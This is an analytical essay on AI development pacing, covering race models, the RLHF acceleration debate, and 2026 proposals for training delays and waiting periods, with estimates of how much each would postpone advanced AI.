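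AI speeds up safety work least where that work depends on people reaching agreement. A government has to notice a problem, consult those affected, pass a law and train people to enforce it. AI can draft the law in minutes, but legislatures still work to their own schedules. If a law takes two years to come into effect, AI will have made two years of progress by then at its usual pace, or the equivalent of 20 years at ten times that pace, and the law will be out of date by that much.

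MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the difficulty by imagining that the past century's changes had happened in ten years. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier. If technology speeds up tenfold and people don't, it is as if technology kept its normal pace but everyone was awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

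AI advisers might help people decide faster and better, and some defences could keep up. Chan and colleagues expect that in cybersecurity, which is mostly digital, attacks and defences could both move at the speed of AI. But they think governments would have to prepare most of their measures in advance and activate them as evidence emerged, because ordinary policymaking would be too slow.

Premise 4 is strongest for this kind of work. A company with a trustworthy AI could finish a technical project after the threshold. But MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some agreements, such as one to share power after advanced AI arrives, are feasible only if people work on them beforehand. Countries and companies have more reason to accept such an agreement while none of them knows who will be ahead. Once one of them has a decisive lead, the others have little to offer it in return.

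## How far a speed-up or a delay moves the date

If faster AI research leaves less time for safety, people should avoid speeding it up and perhaps try to slow it down. How much this helps depends on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose company A would reach the threshold on 1 January and its closest rival, B, six weeks later. If A delays by three months, B still reaches it in mid-February. Safety researchers gain six weeks instead of three months, and A ends up about seven weeks behind B.

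If the leading company, A, speeds up by three months, the threshold comes three months sooner, whatever B does. Acting alone, A can bring the date forward by as much as it can speed up, but can delay it only by the length of its lead. The case against accelerating is therefore stronger than the case for stopping alone.

The example assumes that the two companies advance independently. If B copies A's methods or trains its models on the output of A's, a delay at A slows B too. If A's delay sets B back by a month, the threshold arrives about ten weeks later instead of six. For the same reason, A's advances also speed up B, which brings the threshold closer. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks a leading company can make up for this by setting safety standards that others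 copy.

One researcher's contribution usually matters much less. Suppose someone makes training 1 per cent more efficient, which equals about four days of progress at recent rates. Suppose also that someone else would have found the same improvement six months later. If the threshold is years away, the field will have the method by then either way. The only lasting effect is the extra progress people made with a 1 per cent advantage during those six months, which is far less than four days' worth. Contributions can matter more if nobody else was close to making them or if they attract a lot of money.

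### A race in which safety costs time

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that can get ahead by neglecting safety. Each team has a random skill level, here between 0 and 1, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster for everyone.

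If teams are so hostile that they consider a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, and they all know one another's skill, the second-best team will give up all its precautions to win. The leader's safety level can then be no higher than its lead in skill. With skills of 0.8 and 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The skills of two teams differ by a third on average, so the average risk is 67 per cent. With five teams, the best two differ by only a sixth on average, and the average risk is 83 per cent.

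If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, the risk is lower, at 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five. A team that knows it is behind loses nothing by skimping on safety, which pushes the leader to skimp too. Teams can be safer when they are less hostile to each other. If they value a rival's safe AI half as much as their own, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.6.

The result about knowledge doesn't justify secrecy, because the teams in the model can't make agreements. Real companies could agree to slow down and use information about one another's progress to check that everyone was complying. The result about leads is more useful, because some people want companies to use their lead in this way.

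One of them is Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) says Alexander wants to keep open a plan in which safety-minded companies get as far ahead as possible, pause to make their AI safe, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. Buterin objects that this amounts to an ordinary race between people who think they are the good guys. He is right if the rivals reason the same way. If A and B both speed up by three months, A is still only six weeks ahead, and the threshold comes three months sooner.

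### The dispute over training from human feedback

Safety research can also speed up AI. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Christiano helped develop the method at OpenAI as a step towards making AI do what people want. It also made language models much easier to use. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times as large. OpenAI used the method to train ChatGPT later that year.

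Christiano defended RLHF research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (January 2023). He judged that it had sped up AI only slightly. He argued that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted human feedback anyway as it became more valuable. He expected safety researchers to account for a small part of progress in capabilities, since they were few and were not trying to speed it up. He also thought that holding RLHF back would have led people to underestimate AI for longer and then caused a more abrupt change.

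Critics, including Oliver Habryka of LessWrong, pointed to the billions of dollars of investment that ChatGPT had attracted. Christiano replied that ChatGPT had succeeded mostly because it was a chatbot that was easy to try and few people had noticed how good language models already were. He thought a version trained on examples of good conversations would have had much the same effect. He also wanted critics to consider how much sooner the investment came, instead of attributing all of it to the method.

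Suppose human feedback brought the first hugely popular chatbot forward by three months. The surge in spending on chips then also came three months sooner, and that is the speed-up to count, even if the surge itself amounted to a year of growth. Christiano guesses that a year's acceleration brings the whole timeline forward by half a year, so the threshold would come about six weeks sooner. OpenAI's comparison with GPT-3 shows the value of training a model to be helpful, but it doesn't refute Christiano, because it doesn't show that human feedback was the only good way to do that. The three months is a guess, though, and we can't test what would have happened in 2022 without human feedback.

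### Grace's case against futility

Safety researchers long considered deliberate delay hopeless. Katja Grace of AI Impacts challenged this in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (December 2022), pointing out that societies often hold back valuable technologies, including human cloning, nuclear power and geoengineering. American regulators stopped human trials of vaccines against group A streptococcus for about three decades, although the bacterium killed around 500,000 people a year.

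Grace also questioned the comparison with an arms race. The winner of an ordinary arms race benefits, but a country that builds an AI it can't control may destroy itself along with its rivals. A country that believed this would have no reason to race, even if others were racing. Slowing down also doesn't require a worldwide ban, since researchers can choose other projects, funders can withhold money and companies can agree on precautions.

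The examples show that restraint is possible, but few of the technologies made as much money as AI does now or seemed as likely to give one country power over the others. Grace's argument about races also works only on people who believe in the danger, though by 2026 many of the people building AI said they did.

### What companies and their staff proposed in 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), the signers included senior executives. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The policy institute IFP reads the letter as claiming that companies are close to fully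 automating AI research, that this would be dangerous and that governments should build the option to slow it. OpenAI endorsed the letter and said that the world might at some point need to slow the rate of progress (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

Amodei went further in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that calls for a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He argued that researchers could learn a great deal from current models, and he thought an extra year or two, if used well, could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside companies, coordinating the pace of AI development among democratic countries and then seeking an agreement with authoritarian governments.

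In his November essay, Amodei proposed that after training a significantly more capable model, a company should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. An agency could extend the wait. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

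### How six weeks became two or three days

The AI Futures Project put the training delay into its model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

The result follows from the model's assumption that AI software improves through research, which takes people, AI systems and chips for experiments. Delaying one training run doesn't stop that research. Staff keep looking for better methods with the help of existing AI systems, and they can use what they find when training starts. If methods improve 2.5-fold a year, they get about 11 per cent better in six weeks, so the delayed model may also be better than the one Anthropic would have trained in November.

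The company mainly loses the new model's help with research. As a rough illustration, if the model would have made research 5 per cent faster, 42 days without it would put the company about two days behind. With a speed-up of 8 per cent, the delay would be about three days, and with 50 per cent, two weeks. The estimate is therefore low partly because one new model adds only a little to the help researchers already get from AI.

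Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The same model had assigned a probability of less than 4 per cent to the speed-up METR reported, so the exact number of days deserves little trust. The reasoning behind it is stronger, because a company that delays training but not research delays only part of its progress. Some readers doubted that Anthropic's pause delayed even that much. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend those weeks on the later stages anyway.

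A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same AI Futures model to estimate how long such a period would delay superintelligence. The table compares their results with Lifland's median estimates for earlier milestones.

| Wait before a new model may help with AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
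|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

Research continues during each wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one, as Gould and Bostock explain. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, multiplied the 14-day wait by six generations and got 84 days, which he considered absurdly little. Even that figure overstates the delay, because it assumes that nothing improves during each wait.

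Suppose the newest model makes research twice as fast as it would be without AI, and the model from 60 days earlier makes it 1.8 times as fast. Work that takes a year with the newest model would take about 40 days longer with the older one. If research instead goes twice as fast with the newest model as with the older one, the same work would take two years with the older model. A waiting period therefore slows research most when models are improving fastest, which is why Amodei compares it to the control rods that Fermi's team used to restrain their nuclear reactor. The waiting period also sets a minimum time for each full round of self-improvement, which Ord considers crucial to how fast growth can get.

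Still, 126 days is far short of the year or two that Amodei hoped for. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, a one-year delay would require a wait of almost six months. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests letting companies use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. Another option it suggests is to restrict research directly, for example by requiring companies to spend at least 70 per cent of their computing power on serving customers and 25 per cent on safety work whose code and results they publish. That would leave at most 5 per cent for secret work on capabilities.

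Some proposals would instead stop a company only when it can't show that its next model is safe. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares this to braking only when a car gets near a cliff. Westover argues that nobody yet knows how to show that a dangerously capable model is safe, so auditors would face strong pressure to accept weak arguments. A fixed wait is cruder but doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of the risk, though someone would still have to decide which models are capable enough for the rule to apply.

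### Capture, China and going first

David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, meaning that the rules would serve the companies they are meant to restrain, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). The charge is plausible for mandatory audits and risk assessments, which a large company can afford more easily than a new one. It is less plausible for the waiting period, because the companies with the most capable models would have to wait while others caught up.

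Constantin reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026) that Sacks had said in September that AI companies could slow down without asking for anything in return. He preferred to discipline them through product liability rather than government approval. But a company that slows down alone can delay the threshold only until its rivals reach it. Liability gives companies a reason to avoid harms they could later be sued for, but it works poorly for a loss of control over AI that might leave no court able to enforce a judgement. Sacks also told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the fears were "becoming a panic". If he is right, even a delay with few drawbacks may not be worthwhile.

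Competition from China limits what American rules alone can achieve. Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. That leaves room for a four-month delay, but not for the many years that Lifland thinks are necessary. Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause AI research soon, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. He would rather slow China with chip export controls while also seeking cooperation on safety.

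An American delay might shrink the lead over China by less than the length of the delay. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue that Chinese companies would slow down too, because they would have weaker American models to train on and fewer new methods to steal. Nobody has a good estimate of how much. If a four-month delay in the United States delayed Chinese companies by one month, the American lead would shrink by three months.

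Within the United States, too, companies hesitate to be the first to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to a game in which each player does better by carrying on, though all would prefer that everyone stopped. Decker's *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026), a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, warns that if the leaders paused, less advanced companies would catch up and all of the companies would take more risks. Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years.

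A reader of Amodei's essay put rough numbers on this worry. Suppose things have an 80 per cent chance of going well if Anthropic builds the most powerful AI, 60 per cent if a rival does, and 95 per cent if everyone slows down. If Anthropic stops for good, the chance falls by 20 points if nobody follows and rises by 15 if everyone else slows down too. Stopping is then worthwhile only if it has at least a 57 per cent chance of persuading the others.

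But a company could pause instead of stopping for good. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) recommends that one company stop work on capabilities, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if the others carry on. If a failed attempt lowers the chance only from 80 to 78 per cent, a 12 per cent chance of persuading the others is enough to make the pause worthwhile. These figures are invented, but they show why a pause with an agreed end is much easier to defend. The company would have to set the end date in advance and keep to it, because it will probably be hard to tell whether rivals are following.

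### Time that safety researchers can use

A delay can help safety researchers even if it barely moves the threshold. A 14-day wait in each of six generations gives them 84 days to test new models before those models help build their successors, but delays superintelligence by only 37 days. Anthropic's training delay could do the same. The reader who supplied the 80 and 60 per cent figures noted that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. The value of their safety work does not depend on whether the threshold moves by three days or six weeks. Better protection of the company's models could also slow anyone who would otherwise have stolen them.

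If a delay lasts longer than a company's lead, the extra weeks let a rival overtake it without postponing the threshold further. Gould and Bostock estimate that the 14-day wait would delay a company by about five weeks, so a company with a lead of a few months could adopt it and stay ahead. A 60-day wait would cause a delay of about four months, so a company that adopted it alone might lose its lead before reaching the threshold. If every American company had to observe the same wait, safety researchers would gain the full four months, provided that Chinese companies were at least that far behind.
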